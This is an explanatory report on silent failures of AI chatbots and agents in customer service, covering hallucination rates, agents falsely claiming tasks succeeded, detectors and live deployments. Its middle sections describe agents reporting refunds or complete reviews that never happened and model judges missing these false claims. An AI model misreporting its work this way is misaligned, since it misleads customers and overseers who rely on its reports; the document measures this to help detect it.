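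Errors also come in clusters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, about 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.7. In the smallest model, the rates were about 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.1. Here too, the larger model made fewer unsupported claims in both situations.

A model gives weaker warning signs that it should decline after it has made an unsupported claim. One common way to detect a made-up claim is to have the model answer several times and measure how much the meanings differ. Chakrabarti found that this measure was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that followed another one than for the first in a run. Once a model has made an error, it builds on it more consistently, so both the model and software that monitors its uncertainty are less likely to flag the claims that follow. There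 is more room for this in a long explanation of how to dispute a charge than in a short reply about opening hours.

### How often do the newest models decline?

*AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, scores models by right answers minus wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The highest score on the revised edition is now 67.

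The table follows two developers over that year. The wrong and declined shares are calculated from published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates.

| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Silent share of failures (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55% | about 22% | about 23% | about 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | revised | at most 66% | under 5% | at least 32% | 4% |
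| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The limits for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from two facts on Artificial Analysis' results page. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so at most about 4% of all its responses can be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 takes the first three places at different settings, and the third-highest net score is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be higher than that. With so few errors, it can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

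At the end of the year, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 answered more questions than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and got more right. But when it didn't have the right answer, it still guessed more than half the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon nearly always declined. Both gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro.

Some very small models decline almost as reliably, so a model doesn't need to know much to decline. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8% on the revised edition, and Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at 1% on the original. Such models know few of the answers, so they have to decline nearly everything to get these rates, and few companies would want them as their only source of facts.

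OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made things up in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours of the launch and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI hadn't published the number of test questions. Both pairs of figures show an improvement, but we can't tell from either how often Astra declined or whether the questions were about rare facts.

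### How much of the problem comes from pretraining?

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest to separating a lack of knowledge from a tendency to guess. The two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the older model's hallucination rate as 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the newer model's rate was 38 percentage points lower. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to 22% of all questions, with no visible gain in knowledge. The simplest explanation is a change in training after pretraining, though Google may have changed the pretraining too.

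Each of those wrong answers had both causes, since the model had to lack the fact or fail to recall it, and then answer anyway. It therefore makes little sense to attribute, say, 60% of the errors to pretraining. But the two causes mainly affect different quantities. Pretraining largely determines how many rare facts a model gets right (c), with some help from reasoning when it answers. Later training has more influence on whether the model guesses or declines on the rest (s). Within a year, Google's models went from guessing in 88% of those cases to 4%, although the second figure comes from the revised test. No model's knowledge of rare facts has improved nearly as fast.

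The evidence on grading is weaker. Models have improved much since a prominent test began to penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But developers also had other reasons to reduce made-up answers, including complaints from business customers. Results still differ between developers, which suggests that they make different choices about how many wrong answers to accept in return for more right ones.

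It is also unclear how far this progress extends to customer service. The factual test uses questions about public facts and includes an instruction to answer only if confident. A model that has learned to decline obscure trivia may still explain a delivery option that doesn't exist. It may also overlook that a request matches none of the available intents, as several models often did in the contact-centre test by Laskar and colleagues. An agent that is honest about facts can still report a failed task as done. A company can reduce these errors with its own instructions and checks, but it can't use a low hallucination rate on a public test to predict how often its bot will guess about company rules.

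## How often do agents report success when the task has failed?

Agents falsely reported success in about 6% of 9,876 simulated customer service runs, or more than a third of the runs they failed. Unlike a system that only answers questions, an agent that acts through tools can be wrong about what it has just done. For example, it might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the company's database shows no refund.

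### How an agent reports a refund it never made

Nothing in the basic design of a language-model agent forces its messages to agree with its tool calls. An agent handling a refund may skip the refund tool, call the wrong tool, or call the right one and get nothing useful back, and it can still write "your refund has been processed". In older bots, ordinary software usually sent a prepared confirmation after the refund had gone through.

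Agents are much better at reporting a tool's failure when the tool returns an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests for information that only a tool could supply, and made the tool fail every time. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied, passed on unusable data without a warning, or refused for an invented reason. None of the responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but 45% were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. The rate was 23% for garbled values and 8% for empty results.

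*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on failures that were obvious from the tool's output. With neutral requests, the three main models almost never claimed success. They claimed success 85% of the time when the user insisted on one of a few fixed answers, and often when the user asked them to hide the failure.

Ordinary customers are therefore more at risk from failures that the agent has to notice for itself. For example, if an agent changes the customer's default address instead of redirecting Mr Hale's parcel, the tool will return "ok" because the address change succeeded. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that such weak signals combine with training that rewards answers for looking complete.

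### Counting false successes in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed published τ²-bench runs of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's software checks whether the simulated company's systems end in the state the task required. By that measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for two sets of phrases. The first set indicates completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second indicates a problem or an unresolved matter, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" or "shall I proceed". Runs with only completion phrases counted as false successes, runs with only phrases from the second set as honest failures, and runs with both or neither as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 92 of 100 false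 successes and 91 of 100 honest failures.

The table adds each domain's share of all runs, calculated from the published counts.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| **All** | **9,876** | **1,730** | **36%** | **6%** |

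Another 20% of failures were ambiguous. Counting all of those as false successes would raise the overall figure from 6% to 10% of runs.

The last two columns describe the same silent failures, one as a share of all failures, s, and the other as a share of all requests, (1 − c) × s. "Nearly half of failures" sounds as if agents constantly mislead customers, while "one run in ten" sounds like a moderate error rate.

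A customer who has just read a confirmation may care more about a third figure, the chance that it is false. Of the airline and retail runs that either succeeded or falsely claimed success, 11–12% were false successes. The share of confirmations that are false is probably a little higher, because some successful runs end with a correct refusal instead of a confirmation.

As with factual questions, one kind of failure can make up a larger share of all failures while occurring in a smaller share of runs. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) counts harmful actions in office tasks, such as emailing the wrong person, rather than false claims. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and did harm in 26%, so a little under half of its failures were harmful. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and did harm in 1.9%, so nearly all of its failures were harmful, even though the rate of harmful actions had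 fallen by more than 90%.

### How reliable is the count?

Some of the false successes may have been real, because the benchmark also scores some runs incorrectly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 runs on the retail part of τ²-bench. In eight of them, the agent had done what the customer wanted but was marked as failing. In one example, a customer who was cancelling two flights asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark's reference answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

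An agent that reports success in such a case is telling the truth, but Advani's method would count the report as false. Eight of 112 runs is 7%, compared with the 10% of retail runs that Advani labelled false successes. Benchmark errors could therefore account for about two thirds of the retail figure, but only if Advani's data had the same error rate and the agent claimed success in every affected run. The audit also covered only one model, Kimi K2.6. The experts also found three failures that the benchmark had passed, which Advani's count would miss.

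The label also combines two kinds of error. An agent may report a refund it never made, or make a refund the rules forbid and report it accurately. Both are silent failures because they leave the database in the wrong state and end with a confident message. Checking that the refund exists would expose only the first.

A count of false successes also leaves out runs in which the agent completes the task but says something false about it. An agent might book the right flight but quote another flight's baggage allowance. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) looked for statements that an agent's own records of the chosen item did not support. With Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, 32% of the airline runs marked correct contained such a statement. These runs were about 11% of all its airline runs. With the much newer Gemma 4 31B, 4% of the airline runs marked correct contained one.

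### Which agents and settings produce more of them?

The share of failed runs that were reported as successes varied widely by model in Advani's data. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models, 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking generates long reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, it mostly used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This shows that reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false successes, though evidence from one model can't establish whether reasoning causes them.

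The telecom result is harder to explain. In that domain, the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing settings on a phone, and can see whether the problem is solved. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims. However, telecom was the only such domain, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. If the explanation is right, requests like the one about Mr Hale lack this protection, because a customer can't check where a parcel is going until it arrives.

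### Are false successes confined to hard tasks?

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, payments and email. At the end of a task, the agent can record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so the count doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never recorded "fail", so their status carried no information. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent recorded "success" 1,425 times (76%).

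This figure also leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything, which happened 1,042 times with the two remaining designs. If those runs count as failures without a false claim, the silent share drops from 76% to 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. But false successes make up about 41% of all runs by these two designs, because the agents used models from 2024 or earlier and failed most of the tasks.

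In AppWorld, false successes made up 88% of failures with a recorded status at the easiest difficulty level, 76% at the middle level and 70% at the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success seem to have stopped too early, averaging 23 calls to the apps compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On hard tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged more calls than those that admitted failure (51 against 34).

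The share also differed between apps, at 95% for Spotify tasks and 65% for Amazon tasks. Advani points out that Amazon tasks require concrete changes, such as placing an order, which makes a failure harder to overlook.

Even if failures on easy tasks are more often silent, a customer with an easy request may be less likely to meet a false success, because agents may fail on far fewer easy tasks. Suppose agents fail on 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones (invented rates). With the shares above, false successes would make up about 18% of easy runs and 42% of hard ones.

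Difficulty is also different from rarity. Cancelling an order with three payment methods may be hard but common, and a rare request, such as redirecting a parcel from a neighbour who has died, may need only one tool call. None of these tests records how often real customers make each request, so they can't show whether false successes are more common on rare requests. Agents also falsely reported success on simple tasks, so a company that checks only hard or unusual cases would miss many false successes.

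### Why other studies report different shares

Other studies of silent failure give figures from 17% to 80%, but they count different things.

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents and classed about 75% of their failures as silent. Missing or underspecified output accounted for 48% of failures and wrong facts for 28%. The rest were mostly empty answers, software errors and timeouts. GPT-4o-mini assigned the categories, and nobody checked whether the systems had claimed success.

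Readers may notice when an answer is incomplete, so only the wrong facts are clearly silent failures. Even then, judges can disagree about which answers belong in that category. One system apologised that it could not answer because its tools lacked the necessary function. When Ma and colleagues gave this reply to other judges, one classed it as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive code. They confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed the available tests but remained insecure. The resulting 17% is a share of all runs, so it isn't comparable with the 75% in *MAESTRO*. It also isn't an estimate for code repair in general, because the team chose some tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and every agent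 used GPT-4o-mini.

Many of the systems included a second agent to review the code, but in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the problem. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of weakness. A reviewer that runs on the same model may therefore miss the same problems as the agent it reviews, although the tasks themselves could also explain the similar failures.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers the most recent models in these studies. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked coding agents to review every file in a collection, and software recorded which files each agent opened or searched. A single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. Agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

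Claude Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62. Fable 5's rate was lower mainly because it finished more of its reviews. Across the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were not clearly more honest about incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated because models did not reliably mislead the user with simpler ones. The rate should therefore be much lower on a short customer-service task.

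| Test | What counted as silent | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, all domains | Closing message claims completion | 36% | 6% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | Agent records "success" | 76%, or 49% including runs without a status | 41% |
| MAESTRO | Wrong or incomplete answer | 75% | not published |
| Code repair | Code passes tests but is insecure | not published | 17% |
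| File reviews | Agent claims completeness or omits the gap | 80% | 55% |

The customer service figures are the lowest in the table and the only ones that apply directly to a company's bot. Even so, agents on the airline and retail tasks gave no warning in nearly half of the runs recorded as failures.

### Can software find false successes in the transcripts?

A company can't read every conversation, so it may use a model judge, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five kinds of instructions. Some included a checklist, and others told the judge to go through the conversation step by step.

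The results use AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best judge reached 0.64, and many combinations were close to 0.5. Giving three of the judges the full task description, including the expected actions, did not help, and the best of those three reached 0.63.

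A much simpler detector did better. It counted words and word pairs in the transcripts and learned from labelled runs which ones went with false success. Its AUROC was 0.94 when its training data included other runs of the same tasks and 0.83 when the tasks were new. A version without access to the last message still reached 0.92, which suggests that the detector wasn't just recognising the phrases in that message that the labels depend on.

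When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge, also flagging 10%, found only 13%, but this comparison isn't quite fair. The proportion of false successes in each test set equals the share flagged, times the share of flags that were correct, divided by the detection rate:

- Detector: 10% × 50% ÷ 72% ≈ 7%
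- Judge: 10% × 58% ÷ 13% ≈ 45%

Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes in the second set if it flagged 10% of the runs. The table therefore applies both systems' error rates to the same 1,000 runs, made up of 70 false successes and 930 real ones.

| 1,000 runs, 70 false successes | Word-based detector | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 100 | about 80 |
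| False successes found | 50 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | about 70 |
| False successes missed | 20 | 61 |

The correction leaves the judge's detection rate at 13%, but far fewer of its flags would be correct, only about one in nine. The judge's error rates are rough because they come from about 20 flagged runs.

Confident wording is part of the reason judges do so badly. Advani compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures, and found that they consistently rated the false successes as more likely to be complete, even though the tasks in both groups had failed. Four of the five judges also got slightly better at recognising false successes when they couldn't see the agent's last message.

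Wording can't be the only cause, though. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of honest failures so that they confidently claimed success. This changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in only 11 of 45 cases each. The judges also failed on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls and the best AUROC was 0.54. They tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

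The word-based detector works less well on kinds of task it wasn't trained on, which matters more for rare requests. Its published detection rates at three levels of flagging imply an AUROC of at least 0.91, which suggests they come from the test on familiar tasks rather than the one on new tasks. On requests unlike those in its training data, it would probably find fewer than 72% of false successes. When Advani trained a similar detector on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69. Adding 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain to the training data raised it to 0.83. A company may never see that many failures on a rare kind of request, and would then have to check the agent's claims against company records.

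## What do records from running systems show, and who finds the errors?

In one live test, a language-model agent made errors in 9% of the interactions that experts reviewed, compared with 26% for the older bot running alongside it. Replacing an older bot can therefore reduce errors overall. But the company that ran the test didn't separate rare requests from common ones, and neither did Nubank, Vodafone or the British government in their before-and-after figures. Most of those figures are also counts of transfers, fallbacks or satisfied customers, so they leave out wrong answers that customers believe. In one detailed record of such hidden failures, people found most of them by reading what the system had written.

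### How an error message became a news analysis

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal assistant from eight weeks between April and June 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising its owner's notes, and sends the results to messaging apps. In every incident, it went on failing unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while its automated checks, including 4,286 software tests, reported nothing wrong.

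One nightly job searches about 290 notes for connections between subjects. A language model first picks out interesting points and then combines them into a short analysis. In one incident, the job went wrong in five steps:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character, which cut off a request to the model halfway.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
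3. The job printed error messages to the same output channel as its results, so it stored this message as if it were a point from the notes.
4. The model then received a collection of error messages, with instructions to find connections. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models, and the crisis was invented.
5. The assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

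No check failed, because every step produced output of the expected kind. A simpler program would probably have put the error messages themselves into the digest, where Wu would have recognised them at once. The main fix, a few characters of code, sent error messages to a separate channel. A customer-service agent runs the same risk whenever a tool returns an error page as if it were data.

Wu classed only four of the 22 incidents as fabrication. In one of those, the model failed to respond and a simple script assembled leftover headings into what looked like a weekly review. The largest group, with eight incidents, came from steps that nobody had carried out or from faulty diagnostic tools. This group included the 60-day failure, in which backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied permission. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate,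 and their empty output looked normal. An operator who watched only for made-up answers would have missed most of these failures.

### Who noticed the failures?

Wu estimates that a person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read output, and this continued to find more than the automated checks did. A language model that reviewed each day's output also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it once reported a complete text as cut off.

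Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15, the checks Wu added afterwards would catch at least half of failures of the same kind. Relying on checks written after a failure is a particular problem for rare requests, because these checks help only when something similar happens again, which may take months.

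These figures don't give a failure rate, because Wu counted incidents but not the outputs that were fine. The record includes only failures that stayed hidden for a while, so software tests were bound to have found almost none of them. It also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

Wu was also the system's owner, operator and reader, and so knew what a digest should contain. A customer who asks once about a parcel doesn't know what the answer should contain. The 70% therefore can't be applied to customer service, where customers may notice fewer errors and a company may read only a small sample of conversations.

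### A live test against an older bot

A fair comparison of an old system with a new one requires both to handle the same traffic at the same time. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, made such a comparison at T-Tech, a technology company, on questions about a programme that rewards customers for inviting friends. The older bot recognised 29 intents and followed 20 fixed scenarios. The new agent used an open language model that the team had trained further on past support conversations. It could look up rules and customer records but couldn't change anything.

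For eight days, the team randomly assigned customers to one system or the other, and each system handled about 17,500 conversations. Experts then reviewed 747 randomly chosen interactions without being told which system had produced them. The team counted an error if at least three of five reviewers put it in the same category.

| | Older bot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
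| Customers back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| **Reviewed interactions with an error** | **25.9%** | **9.3%** |
| Action unrelated to the customer's needs | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Question unrelated to the customer's needs | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to the customer's needs | 4.4% | 6.6% |

The older bot's error rate is close to the false-match rates that analysts found when they read dialogues from Norwegian bots in 2019. Its most common error, taking an irrelevant action, probably occurs when a false match starts the wrong scenario. The new agent had fewer chances to make that error because it could only look things up.

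Irrelevant advice is the error most like the confident wrong answers that critics of language models worry about. It rose from 4.4% to 6.6% of interactions, an increase small enough to be chance. Its share of interactions with an error rose from 17% to 71%, mostly because other errors became much rarer.

None of the published categories covers answers that are relevant but false. In an earlier trial, reviewers found that 0.6% of the same agent's answers contained claims that the company's documents or records didn't support. In the main test, they found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. Stoianov and colleagues give neither figure for the older bot, so it's unclear whether false statements became more or less common.

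The result also depended on a lot of preparation. When the team tested the same open model without the extra training, a model judge flagged 69% of its answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 8.6% for the finished agent. A company that connects a model to its documents without such training is unlikely to get T-Tech's results. The finished agent may have done slightly worse after launch, when reviewers found errors in 12% of 13,615 consultations, though the mix of requests may have changed.

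### The requests that the older bot had passed on

The 69% and 8.6% come from a separate test of a language model on 500 past conversations that the older bot had not completed and a human operator had taken over. These requests were not necessarily rare, but they are closer to the long tail than T-Tech's traffic as a whole.

The new agent gave an answer in 88.9% of these conversations. In the rest, it asked a clarifying question, transferred the customer or ended the exchange. According to the model judge, 71.5% of all its responses addressed what the customer needed. Together, these two figures set limits on what happened:

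- At least 60% of the customers would have received an answer that addressed their need. This is 71.5% minus the 11.1% of responses that weren't answers, in case all of those met the need.
- At least 17% would have received an answer that missed it. This is the 28.5% of responses that missed the need, again minus the 11.1%.

Both sides of the debate are therefore right about these requests. The agent handled most of the cases that the older system had transferred to a person, but it gave at least one in six of those customers an irrelevant answer. Some customers who got irrelevant answers would have noticed and asked again, but the test couldn't show this because it stopped after one response. The judge may also have been wrong in some cases, and an answer that addresses a customer's need can still be false.

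The team also tested GPT-5.5 on the same conversations without further training. It answered only 72% of them, and 86% of its answers addressed the customer's need, but 17.5% contained unsupported claims or broke a rule, about twice the rate of T-Tech's agent. The team had trained its own agent to back up its claims, and that agent became more accurate but worse at answering the customer's question.

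T-Tech's figures provide little evidence about requests that nobody planned for. In the earlier trial, customers reached either system only after their conversation had triggered the referral procedure, and the main test probably worked the same way. A message about something else would not have reached the agent.

### Why resolution rates and complaints miss silent failures

Companies often count a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't reach a human employee, but Stoianov and colleagues warn that a conversation can close without the problem being solved. A customer who believes a wrong answer leaves satisfied, doesn't ask for a person and may not complain until much later, if at all.

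Let b be the share of silent failures that customers believe. If every other customer with a failed request ends up with an employee, the company will record a resolution rate of

c + b × (1 − c) × s

where c is again the share of requests handled correctly and s the silent share of failures. The last part of the formula consists entirely of wrong answers. The table applies it to the old and new bots from the earlier invented example, each with 2,000 rare requests. It assumes that customers believe 30% of the old bot's wrong answers, many of which are obviously about something else, and 90% of the new bot's.

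| Invented example | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 (30%) | 1,700 (85%) |
| Silent failures | 400 | 240 |
| Wrong answers that customers believe | 120 | 216 |
| Wrong answers that customers notice | 280 | 24 |
| **Recorded as resolved** | **720 (36%)** | **1,916 (96%)** |

The company would see its resolution rate rise to 96%, when the true rate is 85%. Complaints would be even more misleading. If customers complain only about wrong answers they notice, and do so equally often for both bots, complaints fall by 91%, but silent failures fall by only 40%, and the number of customers who believe a wrong answer rises by 80%. The new bot is still much better overall in this example, but the company would have little idea what its remaining errors were.

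The bias doesn't always favour language models. Customers who give up after "I don't understand" never reach an employee either, so an older bot's resolution rate may count many of them as resolved. Counting customers who come back catches some of them, and some who discover that an answer was wrong. But customers also come back with new questions, and those who still believe a wrong answer won't come back about it.

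Satisfaction scores have much the same problem. With the new agent at T-Tech, errors fell by almost two thirds but satisfaction was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Only about one customer in ten gave a score, and those who did may have cared more about speed or tone than about errors they couldn't see.

### Figures from governments, banks and phone companies

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is another case in which accuracy and satisfaction did not rise together. Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). In the latest survey, 73% of users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. In 2023, when the answers were not yet accurate enough for the site, those figures were nearly 70% and just under 65%,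 according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024). The later survey seems to have had only 45 responses, so satisfaction may have changed more than these figures show.

The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none. Roughly 42% of its failures would then be silent, because the user gets an inaccurate answer instead of no answer. The comparison is with the assistant's own earlier versions, so it doesn't show how an older kind of bot would have done.

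Many of the inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than false. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported case in which the assistant stated a general rule but left out a threshold, and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether the threshold applied. Finding such answers requires people who know the subject. The service's accuracy scores rely partly on subject experts, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that systematically reading conversation logs was central to identifying problems.

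Reviewers also checked accuracy in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and Qiu, 2026; a different Wu). They rated 79.0% of sessions accurate under a company's older workflow and 89.5% under its new agent, which halves the error rate. But the older workflow already retrieved documents for a language model to use, so this study also compares two newer designs.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles the question "Where is my card?" at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Compared with an early version that could only search documents and transfer customers, the share of cases handled without an employee taking over rose by 29 percentage points, and a satisfaction score rose by 37 points. The question is one of the bank's most common, so these gains don't show how well such agents handle rare requests.

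Nubank used model judges to find errors while it developed the agent, and compared their verdicts with labels from its own experts. After the team improved the judges' instructions, four of the judges agreed with the experts in 73–89% of cases. The least reliable one checked the agent's use of delivery data. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a bank can raise its agent's satisfaction score just by sending hard cases to employees, because the score then covers only the easy ones. An agent that rarely has to finish a rare request could therefore look better at handling them than it is.

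Vodafone reports the largest change. Its new assistant in Portugal, which helps customers book appointments, raised the share of requests resolved at the first attempt from 15% to 60%, according to TelecomTV's *Vodafone pumps €140m into GenAI-fuelled CX revamp*. The figure is Vodafone's own, and booking an appointment is not a rare request.

IBM's *Redesigning conversational assistant to improve performance* reports that misunderstood messages at Vodafone Ireland fell by 80% after the company moved to a newer version of software that IBM sells. The figure probably counts mostly fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the customers who no longer get one now get a right answer rather than a wrong one.

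### Did common requests get worse?

Reviews of voice assistants suggest that using a language model can improve how they handle unusual requests but worsen how they handle some common ones. Amazon and Google have been replacing older assistants, which carried out a limited range of spoken commands, with versions built on language models.

According to Consumer Reports, the old Alexa often told one user that it wasn't sure how to help, while the new version, Alexa+, understands the same person almost every time. The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) describes Alexa+ as better at requests with several steps, such as setting three timers at once, but noticeably worse than the original at some basic tasks. More than a year later, the reviewer in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), who had used Alexa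 for years to switch lights and set timers, turned Alexa+ off after a week because it had spoiled what used to work.

A plausible reason is that, for commands designers have tested thousands of times, the older design runs a fixed action, while a language model has to generate the right action each time.

Amazon (2026) reports that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as they did with the old version. That suggests people find it useful, but requests that customers have to repeat also add to the count. The reviews, by contrast, may exaggerate how common the problems are, since each describes one person's experience.

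Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it* (2026) describes the same trade-off at Google. The older assistant often replied "Sorry, I don't understand", even to basic questions, while Gemini answered almost anything. But Gemini carried out commands with two or more parts only about half the time, though these had long worked on the old assistant.

The reviewer also asked how long to blanch broccoli before putting it in the air fryer, and the speaker transcribed "air fryer" as "Air France". The old assistant would probably have given no answer, but Gemini gave sensible general advice on blanching without indicating that it had missed part of the question. The speaker had no screen to show the transcription. When the reviewer repeated the question for the article, Gemini transcribed every word correctly and gave a completely different answer.

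## Can a system answer more rare requests and still admit what it cannot do?

A system can answer more requests and still admit most of its failures if something reliably separates its wrong answers from its right ones. A model's own confidence does this only moderately well, so a bot that relies on it must withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Checks against a company's data can do much better, but somebody has to write them, which is hardest for requests nobody foresaw.

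### What a confidence threshold costs

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the bot declines to answer whenever the score is below a threshold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 75% of questions right. Its right answers tend to have higher scores than its wrong ones, but the two groups' scores overlap about as much as they do for real models. The table shows the results of five thresholds on 1,000 questions, calculated from the paper's score distributions.

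| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Wrong, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 709 | 187 | 104 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 606 | 129 | 265 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 451 | 76 | 473 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 248 | 31 | 721 | 11% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.2 prevents 63 wrong answers and loses 41 right ones. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents 45 and loses 203. The best of these thresholds is 0.2 if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as declining, and 0.8 if it does ten times as much.

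Yona and colleagues calculate that a system that reduced its wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions would also withhold 52% of its right answers. It would then answer about 41% of questions, and about 12% of those answers would still be wrong.

Better calibration wouldn't help. The scores had already been adjusted so that answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, but this doesn't make right answers any easier to tell from wrong ones. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two. It was 0.71 in the simulation, and published methods mostly reach 0.70–0.85 on factual questions. At 0.85, the same reduction would mean losing about 28% of the right answers, and keeping the loss below 5% would take an AUROC of at least 0.95. The newest models may do better. Gemini 4 Carbon nearly always declined when it didn't have the right answer, but it's unclear how many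 right answers it also withheld.

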